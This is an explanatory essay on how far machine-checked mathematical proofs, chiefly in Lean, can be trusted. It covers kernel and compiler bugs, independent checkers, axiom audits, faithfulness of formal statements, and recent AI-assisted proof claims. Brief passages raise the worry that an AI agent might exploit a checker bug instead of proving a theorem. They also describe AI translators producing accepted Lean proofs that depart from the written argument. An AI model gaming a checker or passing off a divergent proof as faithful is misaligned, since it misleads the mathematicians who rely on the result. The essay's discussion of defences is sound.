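Other proof assistants have had the same problem. *Truth Without Comprehension* mentions a bug in Coq's kernel that briefly let it accept false theorems in the early 2010s. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, reports soundness bugs in Isabelle, which he helped build, and expects that someone could find another at any time.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, attributes the sudden increase to AI. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he recalls that people had found very few such bugs for years, until AI models became good at finding them. Some people also began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless asked to.

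Finding a bug in the kernel doesn't mean that earlier proofs are wrong, because an ordinary proof is unlikely to depend on the bug. Anyone who still has a proof can recheck it with the repaired kernel.

### Compilers, operating systems and processors

A kernel can also be correct as written and go wrong when it runs. *Truth Without Comprehension* cites a lecture in which Ken Thompson showed that a doctored compiler can put a fault into a correct program. Reading the kernel's source code would not reveal such a fault. Some compilers, such as CompCert for the language C, have formal proofs of correctness, but they too depend on other software and on a physical machine.

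Most compiler faults are ordinary mistakes. On 31 October 2025, Irving (2025) reported that Lean's kernel calculated a number as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, while compiled code calculated the same number as 1. Lean lets users accept the result of compiled code as a proof step, so combining the two results gave a contradiction. Lean's developers had a fix in less than five hours. The fault didn't affect proofs that don't use compiled code in this way. Lean records an extra axiom for proofs that do, so an audit can identify them.

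The runtime, the software that supports a program while it runs, can also fail. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits presented a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was short enough for a margin. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, explains that it exploited a fault in the way Lean extracts pieces of text. Lean marked the proof as correct even though the kernel's rules were fine. The fault was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

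Lean proofs pose a further risk because Lean is a general programming language, and compiling a proof runs code included in the proof. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), the instructions for checking a proof about error-correcting codes, warns that malicious code in the proof or in Lean could corrupt the check or destroy the reader's files. Comparator guards against this by compiling the proof in isolation and passing only a plain-data export to the checkers.

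The processor must also be trusted, because a fault in it could turn a rejection into an acceptance. In 1994 Intel's Pentium turned out to give wrong results for certain divisions. That fault would probably not have affected a checker, which mostly compares symbols and works with whole numbers. *Truth Without Comprehension* also lists the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, but they matter little here because they leak secret data and don't change the result of a calculation.

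Repeating the check helps against random faults, such as a flipped bit in memory, because the same fault is unlikely to happen twice. It doesn't help against a flaw in the processor's design if both runs use the same model. People need a different model of processor to guard against that, and a different compiler to guard against compiler bugs.

### When do several checkers help?

Running a second kernel reduces the risk only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two kernels wrongly accepts one in 1,000 bad proofs. If their errors are unrelated, one bad proof in a million gets past both. But if a tenth of each kernel's errors come from code that one programmer copied from the other, at least one bad proof in 10,000 gets past both. Adding eight more kernels with the same copied code would not bring the rate below one in 10,000.

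Lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's checker, also contained the Collatz bug, because its code for the relevant kind of definition is a translation of the official kernel's code. Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, did make the check that the other two lacked. It still accepted Kumar's disproof, because the version people used had an unrelated bug. Bailey's project had fixed that bug about a week earlier.

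It would be strange for one proof to trigger two unrelated bugs by accident. According to de Moura, the disproof was built so that the old version of nanoda would accept the part that the kernel never checked. The calculation above assumes that bad proofs aren't aimed at particular bugs, but a prover that knows the bugs in both checkers can write a proof that exploits both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

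Paulson takes the episode as evidence against storing proofs for independent checkers. He knows of no case in which such a checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere that doesn't start when the first one breaks down. In his view, storing proofs also caused the failure, since systems that do so tend to put too much into the kernel.

He may be right about the design, but few false proofs have got past a kernel, so the record doesn't show much about how well a second checker would catch them. Lean's official notice confirms that nanoda didn't share the kernel's bug, and an up-to-date nanoda would presumably have rejected the disproof. The notice sensibly advises people who may receive malicious proofs to update both programs.

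By December 2026, Breitner had counted 36 checkers in a public comparison called the Lean Kernel Arena. Lean includes several of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a proof and runs the official kernel and four others on it. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when its memory becomes corrupted, instead of continuing with a possibly wrong answer.

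### Who checks the checker?

People can prove that one checker is correct instead of writing more of them. Breitner first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. He started on 30 July 2026 and gave up after some weeks because the program had to do too much extra work. He then turned to con-leche, a Lean program with one general proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

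The theorem about con-leche is that every collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory. In this model, a false proposition is an empty set, and a proof of a proposition is an element of its set. An accepted proof of a contradiction would therefore be an element of the empty set, which is impossible. This rules out programming mistakes like the one in the Collatz case, as well as flaws in the part of Lean's logic that con-leche supports. The guarantee doesn't slow con-leche down, since it checks all of Mathlib with about 30% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

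However, the theorem is about con-leche's method, and a compiler still has to turn that method into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved in Lean that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. If Lean's compiler has a bug that affects con-leche, the Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same one.

Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, even though the kernel is the program that people wanted to rely on less. The argument is circular, but it still has some force, because the guarantee can fail only if the kernel has a bug that lets through a mistake in this particular proof. Someone could also check the proof with nanoda, and then check nanoda with something else. But no other program checks the last one, so at some point people have to read code or rely on experience.

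*Truth Without Comprehension* concludes from this regress that accepting machine proofs will remain precarious until there are deeper ways of establishing trust. That seems too pessimistic, because each extra check removes some ways for a false theorem to get through, and those that remain require more and more coincidences. The process never reaches certainty, but the same is true when a mathematician rereads a proof.

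By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Lean therefore cannot prove, from its own axioms alone, that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts a proof of a contradiction. The proof about con-leche avoids this problem by assuming that the set theory in its model is consistent.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust the system anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that it is consistent. The grounds for believing the axioms have to come from outside the system. Gödel's theorem has no bearing on compilers or processors, which would be just as fallible if Lean could prove itself consistent.

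### Placeholders and extra axioms

A correct kernel can also accept a proof with a hole in it if the author marks the hole. In Lean the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. It lets people work on the later parts of an argument first, and Lean displays a warning. Here is an example:

```
theorem step (n : Nat) : n < 2 ^ n := by sorry
theorem result : 1000 < 2 ^ 1000 := step 1000
#print axioms result
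```

The first theorem has the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. The second uses the first, and a reader who looked only at the second would see nothing suspicious. The last line lists every axiom on which `result` depends, including those used through other theorems. The output is `sorryAx`, the axiom behind the placeholder. This axiom implies every statement, so `sorry` would have worked equally well for the false claim that 2<sup>n</sup> is always less than n.

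An author can also declare a difficult lemma as a new axiom. Lean then gives no warning about a missing proof, but the same command lists the axiom by name. If the list contains anything besides the three standard axioms, the proof establishes the theorem only if the added axioms are true. This is why Szeider could not claim the hexagon theorem from his run.

Before the audit, someone has to make sure Lean has processed the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, covers both whether the project compiles and whether Lean is checking the proof. A project can compile without errors because nothing in it refers to the file with the proof, so Lean never checks that file.

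If the author may be dishonest, the audit has to run separately from the proof, since code in the proof could change what the command prints. SafeVerify is one tool for this. According to its page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, it compares a compiled file of target theorems with a compiled file of submitted proofs. People can use it to check the published solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad from ByteDance's AI system Seed Prover, and it has been used on some submissions to a public ranking of AI provers.

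Auditing a proof's axioms doesn't reveal whether its definitions are right. In May 2025, González announced in *MENTA v6* a Lean proof, "verified without sorry", that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Five minutes later, another user pointed to a line that its own comment described as a stub for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

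The largest test of these precautions so far came in November 2026, from work on the Riemann Hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), they began in earnest on 6 October, had the decisive idea on 15 November, and reached a more general result the next day. On 20 November Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

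Two of the code's five main theorems are the Riemann Hypothesis and the corresponding statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes close relatives of the zeta function. The code doesn't cover the broader conjectures that some people also call the generalised Riemann Hypothesis.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking at once and kept a public log. The version of 22:05 UTC on the day of the release, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, already contained these results:

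| Checker | Language | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | compiled files, one by one | accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | Lean | compiled files, one by one | accepted all, five of them only with a higher limit on steps |
| nanoda | Rust | complete export | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Lean | complete export | accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
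| con-leche and con-ron, versions included with Lean | Lean, Rust | complete export | declined, because they didn't support one type in the proof |
| Official kernel | C++ | complete export | still running |

The two older programs declined the proof because they could not process all of it, but they found no mistake in it. Sutherland also audited the axioms and found that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the files declare none of their own. He confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had tampered with the library the proof relies on.

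The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same export. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* lists con-ron and the official kernel among the programs that had accepted the export. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Sutherland's own run of the official kernel was still unfinished on 22 November, so the communities were probably relying on someone else's run. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that all the kernels accepted the proof.

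ENTER.CO also describes a rebuild on a machine with no network connection, which reproduced the 61.6-billion-byte export exactly. The outlet wrongly says that both con-leche and nanoda have a formal proof of correctness. Only con-leche does, and nanoda is valuable because it was developed separately.

Alpöge took the formal statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described it more than a year earlier in a peer-reviewed paper, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). For the check, the community put this statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. Experts in number theory and Lean had already examined the definition. The communities' announcement of 21 November contradicts a claim Hindustan Times made several days after the release, that nobody outside Alpöge's team had reported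 confirming that the statement was the real problem.

The proof could fail if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once, which the newsletter Understanding AI claims is the only way it can fail. It could also fail if Lean's logic had a flaw, because every correct checker would then accept the same false proofs. The theorem about con-leche makes such a flaw unlikely. Sutherland compiled the files with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault behind the joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But nanoda doesn't run on Lean's runtime, so that fault can't explain why nanoda accepted the export.

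A sceptic might be more concerned that Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and that Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A shared mistake would be a reasonable worry if all the evidence came from programs written by one AI model. But Bailey's nanoda and the official kernel are older, people other than Sutherland repeated the checks, and anyone with about 50 GB of memory can do so again.

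James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times, while Xataka quotes Sutherland as saying the chance of an error is "approximately zero". Since several kernels have checked the proof, Sutherland's estimate seems more accurate, at least for the claim that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms.

Alpöge doesn't understand the whole proof. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, but Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. In a footnote he admitted that he was not yet an expert in these parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics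 around it. On 24 November he added that the code was "full of garbage" that he should have removed. Unnecessary material makes a proof harder to read but doesn't affect whether it is valid.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, takes longer to accept one. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft that explains the proof's methods.

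Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a rival proof, a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI and had shown the draft to other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November, so for now it is less certain than the Lean proof, whose 17 million lines are too many for people to read. If Masullo's proof holds up, it will confirm the hypothesis independently of any faults in Lean.

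### The Yang–Mills claim

OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is much harder to assess. One of the Clay Institute's prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and has a property called a mass gap. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved existence. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI had not released it. A committee of five physicists was to decide what to do with the proof, and wanted to be convinced it was correct before publishing it.

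In early November outsiders still had neither the Yang–Mills proof nor a formal version of it to check. They had only OpenAI's word for it, and OpenAI's own committee was not yet convinced. A patient expert might read the proof's 1,147 pages in a year. Nobody could read Alpöge's code in that time, but outsiders could run a checker on it within hours of its release.

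## Does the checked statement say what was asked?

A checker tests a proof against its formal statement, including the definitions, but cannot check whether that statement matches the question people had in mind. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Someone asks an AI model to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean, and the model writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean accepts the proof because there are also infinitely many primes.

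Anyone who read the translation would notice that slip. Mistakes in definitions are easier to miss, because a definition can look right but fail in a special case. In another example from Bastounis and colleagues, a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number, counting from 0, for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)<sup>2</sup> = r<sup>2</sup> + 2r + 1. But x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so neither n nor r exists.

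The remark still compiles in Lean if the translator uses `sInf`, a library function for the smallest element of a set. By convention, `sInf` returns 0 for an empty set of whole numbers, so n is 0, r is 1, and the equation becomes 4 = 4. A more careful translator could use `Nat.find`, which also returns the smallest number with a given property but requires a proof that such a number exists. The translation would then fail and reveal the gap.

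### Swapping two quantifiers

The phrases "for every" and "there is" are quantifiers, written ∀ and ∃ in formal languages. Changing their order can change a theorem completely. Here are two statements about maps, where `Enough M k` means that k colours are enough for the map M:

```
A:  ∀ M, ∃ k, Enough M k
B:  ∃ k, ∀ M, Enough M k
```

Statement A is that, for every map, some number k of colours is enough. This is trivial because k may depend on the map. A map with a million countries may use a million colours, one for each country.

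Statement B is that one number of colours, k, is enough for all maps. This takes work to prove. Heawood's 1890 argument establishes it with k = 5, and the four colour theorem with k = 4.

Both statements are true, so a checker will accept a correct proof of either. Someone who wanted a proof of B and received one of A would have a valid proof of a statement with almost no content.

### The constant in the Kepler conjecture

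A question about the order of quantifiers arose over the Kepler conjecture, which claims that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The claim needs interpretation because an infinite packing has no finite total volume. In *The Kepler Conjecture*, Hales took it to mean a bound on the density inside a spherical container as the container's radius tends to infinity.

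The formal version represents balls of radius 1 by their centres. It can be put into words as follows:

*For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the container of radius r around the origin holds at most πr<sup>3</sup>/√18 + cr<sup>2</sup> centres of V.*

Dividing by r<sup>3</sup> gives a density of at most π/√18, or about 0.7405, plus c/r. The c/r term allows for balls near the container's wall and approaches zero as r grows. Hales recalls that the team took care to state the theorem without mentioning volume, so instead of checking a formal definition of volume, readers only have to check a few simpler notions, such as the distance between two points and the number of points in a set.

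*On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"* (Scharf, 2017) points out that c depends on the packing in Hales's account. The formal statement uses the same quantifier order, with c after V. Scharf explains that this is enough for the Kepler conjecture, because c/r tends to 0 for each packing, whatever its c. But it is not enough for a claim about how many balls fit into a given container. A packing of only N balls satisfies the formula trivially with c = N, since cr<sup>2</sup> is then at least N.

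A claim about containers needs one constant that works for all packings. Scharf calculated one from Hales's proofs, and Hales gives its value as 24,373. The resulting bound is weak because it falls below a density of 100% only once the container's radius is about 94,000 times that of a ball.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* misreads Scharf when it presents this case as a documented mismatch and claims that the intended statement requires a single constant. The formal statement is faithful to the Kepler conjecture, and would be unfaithful only to the stronger claim about containers. As this mistake shows, readers can understand a formal statement correctly and still misjudge whether it is faithful because they are wrong about the original question.

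### Fetzer's argument and the regress

A program can't compare the formal statement with the original question. The philosopher James Fetzer raised a similar problem about software in his 1988 article *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, he argued that formal verification establishes relations among formal objects, such as a program's text and its specification. It cannot establish that a formal object corresponds to something outside the formal system, which in his case was the behaviour of a physical machine.

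The paper applies this to mathematics, with the informal question in place of the machine. Suppose we want a mechanical test of whether a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q:

1. The test can only compare formal objects, so someone first has to write Q in the formal language. Call the result S′.
2. A prover shows that S and S′ agree, and a checker confirms the proof.
3. We still have to find out whether S′ means the same as Q, which is the question we started with.

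Writing a third version of the statement only repeats the problem. At some point a person has to judge whether a formal text means what they had in mind. The paper concludes that testing faithfulness cannot be mechanised, even in principle.

The argument shows that no formal proof can establish faithfulness, but it doesn't show that a machine can't judge it. A language model can read the question in English, so it doesn't need S′. Its verdict is not a proof and may be wrong, but the same is true of a mathematician's. The regress also doesn't imply that the final judgment is difficult, because S′ may be far easier to read than S.

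Bastounis and colleagues give a different argument that faithful translation is hard. In their textbook example, x + y = n can be replaced by any polynomial equation from an infinite list. If these equations have at least nine unknowns besides n, no program can determine for every equation on the list whether the number n exists, even with a way to tell which programs eventually stop. They infer that no AI translator can always tell when it should refuse to translate.

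The mathematical result seems right, but translators can largely avoid the problem. They can express what the author wrote without knowing whether n exists, by using `Nat.find` and leaving the proof of existence as a visible gap. Human translators still translate textbooks, even though they can't solve this problem in general either.

### Ways to catch a wrong statement

Using definitions from a shared library makes the final judgment easier. Many people have used Mathlib's definitions, and anyone who builds on a wrong one is likely to run into theorems that make no sense. Alpöge's proof takes its statement of the Riemann Hypothesis from Mathlib, which is one reason to trust that statement. But a mistake in a shared definition is more harmful, because it affects every result that relies on that definition. Libraries also lack many of the specialised concepts that research uses.

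For new definitions, people can prove sanity lemmas, which are small facts that should hold if the definition is right. The faulty definition of a prime in the first section let 4 count as prime, so anyone who tried to prove that 4 is not prime would have discovered the mistake. In the textbook example, a good sanity lemma is that x + y = n has no solution for the n that Lean used, which fails because 0 + 0 = 0. The instructions for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, mention "testing the definitions" as a use for proofs and rule out lengthy ones, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms. Sanity lemmas take little work to prove, but they only catch mistakes that someone thought to test for.

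Two people can also formalise the same question independently and have a prover show that their versions are equivalent. But if both versions are already proved, their equivalence is no evidence that they mean the same thing, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. For example, "there are infinitely many odd numbers" is equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes" simply because both are true. The same goes for statements A and B about maps.

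The definitions themselves have to be compared, for every object they apply to. For example, the prover could try to show that exactly the same whole numbers are prime under both definitions. If one of them is the faulty definition, the attempt fails at 4.

Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, needed a proof of this kind. The part done in Isabelle treated a graph as planar if a certain algorithm generated it, and nobody could tell from reading the code whether the algorithm missed any planar graphs. Hales designed this algorithm around 1993, without formal proof in mind. He later had to prove in HOL Light that a translation of a translation of a translation of his old Java program was correct, and he calls this a very unpleasant experience.

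Agreement between two versions is good evidence if their authors worked separately. But if both misunderstood the question in the same way, their definitions will agree and still be wrong. This is a particular worry if copies of one AI model wrote both versions.

### Can AI models review the statements?

In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta's paper claimed that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent reported that, for the algebraic geometry book, the project had proved exactly the parts already in Mathlib.

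This is poor evidence for machine review, although these two complaints concern individual books and newer models may do better. Bastounis and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches between a paper and its Lean proof. It described one in each of two places, taking just over three minutes each time. They had made the task much easier by telling the model where to look and that they suspected a problem. They then examined both places in detail. An AI reviewer is useful here because people can check a mismatch it points out, though a report of no mismatches is much harder to check.

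### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results by an internal model, each with a proof in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the problems had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. The statements were unusually easy to find because the release put them in twelve short files, separate from the proofs.

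The 379-to-1 ratio of proof length to statement length, mentioned in the first section, comes from *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. Its two authors are a strategy consultant and a researcher at a management school, so their figures are worth checking. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* confirms part of their account. The ten main files contain no `sorry` and declare no axioms. The release lists only Lean's three standard axioms and names twelve main results. `sorry` does appear in the separate statement files, where it stands in for the proofs.

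noze's account does not confirm the lengths or the number of definitions, but measuring files takes no mathematical training. It takes more expertise to say what the count of definitions means. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* found 218 local definitions, written for this release instead of taken from Mathlib, in support of 38 theorem statements. The number varies widely, from 3 for a result in Ramsey theory to 60 for one about spherical codes.

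One result is about the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. Some encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers rely on this being hard. The statement comes with 40 local definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines and of NP, a standard class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If these definitions are wrong, the theorem may be true but have no bearing on how hard the problem is.

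The paper criticises OpenAI for not using library definitions wherever they existed. This is good advice, but the paper doesn't establish how many of the 218 definitions had counterparts in Mathlib. Some were probably unavoidable.

OpenAI's records describe the whole release as "agent-reviewed", though the paper concedes that this doesn't prove no human read the statements. The paper proposes that anyone publishing machine proofs should report who reviewed the statements, what qualifications the reviewers had, and which definitions are local. It points out that computing for the model cost less than $2,000 per problem, so claims can now appear much faster than the few qualified experts can read them.

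### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The fourth of the ten results soon became controversial. Every group has an associated algebra of operators, its group von Neumann algebra, and quite different groups can have the same one. Alain Connes conjectured that this can't happen for groups that satisfy two conditions:

- Every element x other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates gxg<sup>−1</sup>. This is the infinite conjugacy class condition, or ICC.
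- The group has Kazhdan's property (T), which restricts how it can act on Hilbert spaces, a generalisation of ordinary space to any number of dimensions.

OpenAI's model produced a claimed counterexample, an infinite family of different groups that meet both conditions and share one algebra. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* describes what followed. Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that the groups do not satisfy ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and commentators found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. The critique seemed to be machine-generated, and the institution it named seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right.

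The dispute was unresolved on 28 August. The paper identified no specialist who had read the 223 lines of the formal statement and publicly explained what they mean. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, presents the counterexample as a mathematical result, but it cites OpenAI's own paper, so its entry is not independent confirmation.

The paper attributes this to the limits of checking and says that reading the statement alone could not settle the ICC question, but its own description suggests otherwise. The formal statement includes ICC as an explicit condition and defines it in the standard way. The critics doubted that lemmas about one kind of group apply to the groups actually used, but Lean would reject a proof that applied a lemma to groups it doesn't cover. If the description is accurate and the kernel checked the proof correctly, the groups in the Lean proof satisfy ICC. The critique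 could still be right about the written paper if that paper describes different groups.

A specialist would do better to examine the other definitions. For example, the release defines property (T) by a condition on Hilbert spaces "in the same universe" as the group. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes to avoid contradictions like Russell's, so this definition leaves out Hilbert spaces at higher levels. The restriction looks harmless for countable groups. If a countable group fails the condition on some large Hilbert space, it also fails on a much smaller subspace, which has a copy in the lowest universe. But a reader needs to know the theory to see this, and the statement has 21 more local definitions.

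*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* also reports at least three independent machine-generated counterexamples to the conjecture, from different laboratories. They make it more likely that the conjecture is false, but they don't show that OpenAI's formal statement expresses the conjecture correctly.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can "blow up", meaning some quantity, such as the fluid's speed, becomes infinite in a finite time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that about ten thousand agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and that writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

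In the theorem, a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Quanta Magazine titled its 2026 article *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that by "the Navier–Stokes problem" most people mean the versions without such a force. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. So a formal statement can accurately express one version of a famous problem without settling the version most people care about.

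Quanta Magazine says the check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Scientific American says the check "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct. But OpenAI published both a paper for people to read and a proof in Lean, and in October 2026 Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two contain different arguments.

They show how this can happen with the theorem that x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup> and asked for a Lean version. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it equals −1 and the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

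Bastounis and colleagues explain that such a model keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether the code follows the written argument. If the written argument has a mistake, the model can get its code accepted only by departing from that argument.

They describe two differences in the Navier–Stokes case. One is in a lemma about solving an equation on a torus for an unknown function, given a function F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker.

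The extra derivative comes from a sum over the waves that make up F:

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, a wave of frequency k has a size of at most about 1/k<sup>m+4</sup>.
2. Solving the equation can multiply this by about k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by k<sup>m</sup>. That leaves 1/k<sup>3</sup>.
3. On a two-dimensional torus, the number of waves with frequency near k is proportional to k. Together they contribute about 1/k<sup>2</sup>, and the sum of 1/k<sup>2</sup> over all k is finite.

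The Lean proof uses terms of size 1/k<sup>4</sup> instead of 1/k<sup>3</sup>, which requires one more derivative of F. This probably doesn't affect the final theorem, because F is smooth and so has as many derivatives as the proof requires.

The other difference is larger. The paper shows that two solutions to a version of the problem have the same velocity, partly by bounding an effect of the difference in their pressures. Its bound depends on how large the difference in velocity is within a region, while the bound in Lean also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The paper cites a known theorem about certain operators, but the Lean proof relies on a simpler fact about them that is easy to prove from scratch. That may be why the model chose a different route. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

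They stress that they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is correct, and neither difference is an error in the paper. They expect to find more mismatches in that paper and in a companion paper on the Euler equations, though they have taken only a preliminary look at the Euler paper.

A mismatch between two proofs is a different problem from a wrong formal statement, which would mean that nobody has proved the theorem people asked for. Here the final theorem seems fine. Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. But the paper lacks support, and it is the version that mathematicians read and whose lemmas they may want to use. Someone who needs the bound with m + 4 derivatives can't rely on Lean for it and has to check the paper's argument.

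OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. This is plausible and would explain both differences, but it would also mean that Lean has checked only one of them. The repository describes the Lean code as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, which a reader could easily take to include the lemmas. At the Royal Society in late October, Kevin Buzzard said that the AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

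Formal proofs often depart from the original. Hales divides people who formalise proofs into scribes, who copy the text faithfully, and revisionists, who overhaul it. He counts himself among the revisionists, but he also wrote a book that describes the rewritten proof of the Kepler conjecture. He labelled the book's lemmas with seven-letter codes that also appear in the formal proof, so readers can look up what the proof assistant checked for each one.

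Keeping the two texts aligned took a lot of effort. Someone checking OpenAI's paper, which is more than 120 pages long, would have to judge whether every lemma is faithful, instead of just one final theorem. Bastounis and colleagues expect this to become harder as formal proofs grow, and point to Anthropic's recent 13-million-line translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

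## Does a machine-checked proof give us knowledge?

Suppose a checker has accepted the bot's proof, and experts have read the formal statement and agree that it is faithful. They have good reason to believe the theorem, but philosophers disagree about what kind of reason it is. Knowledge is a priori if its justification doesn't depend on observing the world, and a posteriori, or empirical, if it does. Anyone who has followed Euclid's proof knows a priori that there are infinitely many primes, while someone who reads a thermometer knows the temperature empirically. Someone who sees "accepted" on a screen has learned about mathematics from a physical device, so it isn't obvious which case this resembles.

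### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that people know the four colour theorem in much the same way as they know the temperature. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Mathematical proofs are convincing, formalisable and surveyable.
2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalisable but not surveyable, because nobody could go through the computer's part in a lifetime.
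3. People accept the computer's part because they think the machine and its program are reliable.
4. Their confidence in the machine rests on "a complex set of empirical factors".
5. They therefore know the theorem only empirically.

Tymoczko described the proof as a traditional one with a gap that a well-designed experiment fills. In his view, mathematicians who call the result a theorem have changed what they mean by "proof". He thought they would also have to revise four common beliefs: that all theorems are known a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it relies on proofs and never on experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than any result of natural science.

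Tymoczko illustrated the third step with a story about Martians. Simon, a Martian mathematician, is so brilliant that his colleagues start accepting results whose proofs only he can follow, and "Simon says" becomes a respectable reason for believing a theorem. Tymoczko argued that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have much better evidence that computers are reliable.

The conclusion is about how people know the theorem, so it doesn't make the theorem itself empirical. Saul Kripke had already drawn this distinction with a similar example. Someone may learn from a computer that a large number is prime before any person has worked it out. They then know empirically what a sufficiently patient person could know a priori. So even if all five steps are right, they give no reason to think that mathematics has empirical content.

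### Why would a proof have to be surveyable?

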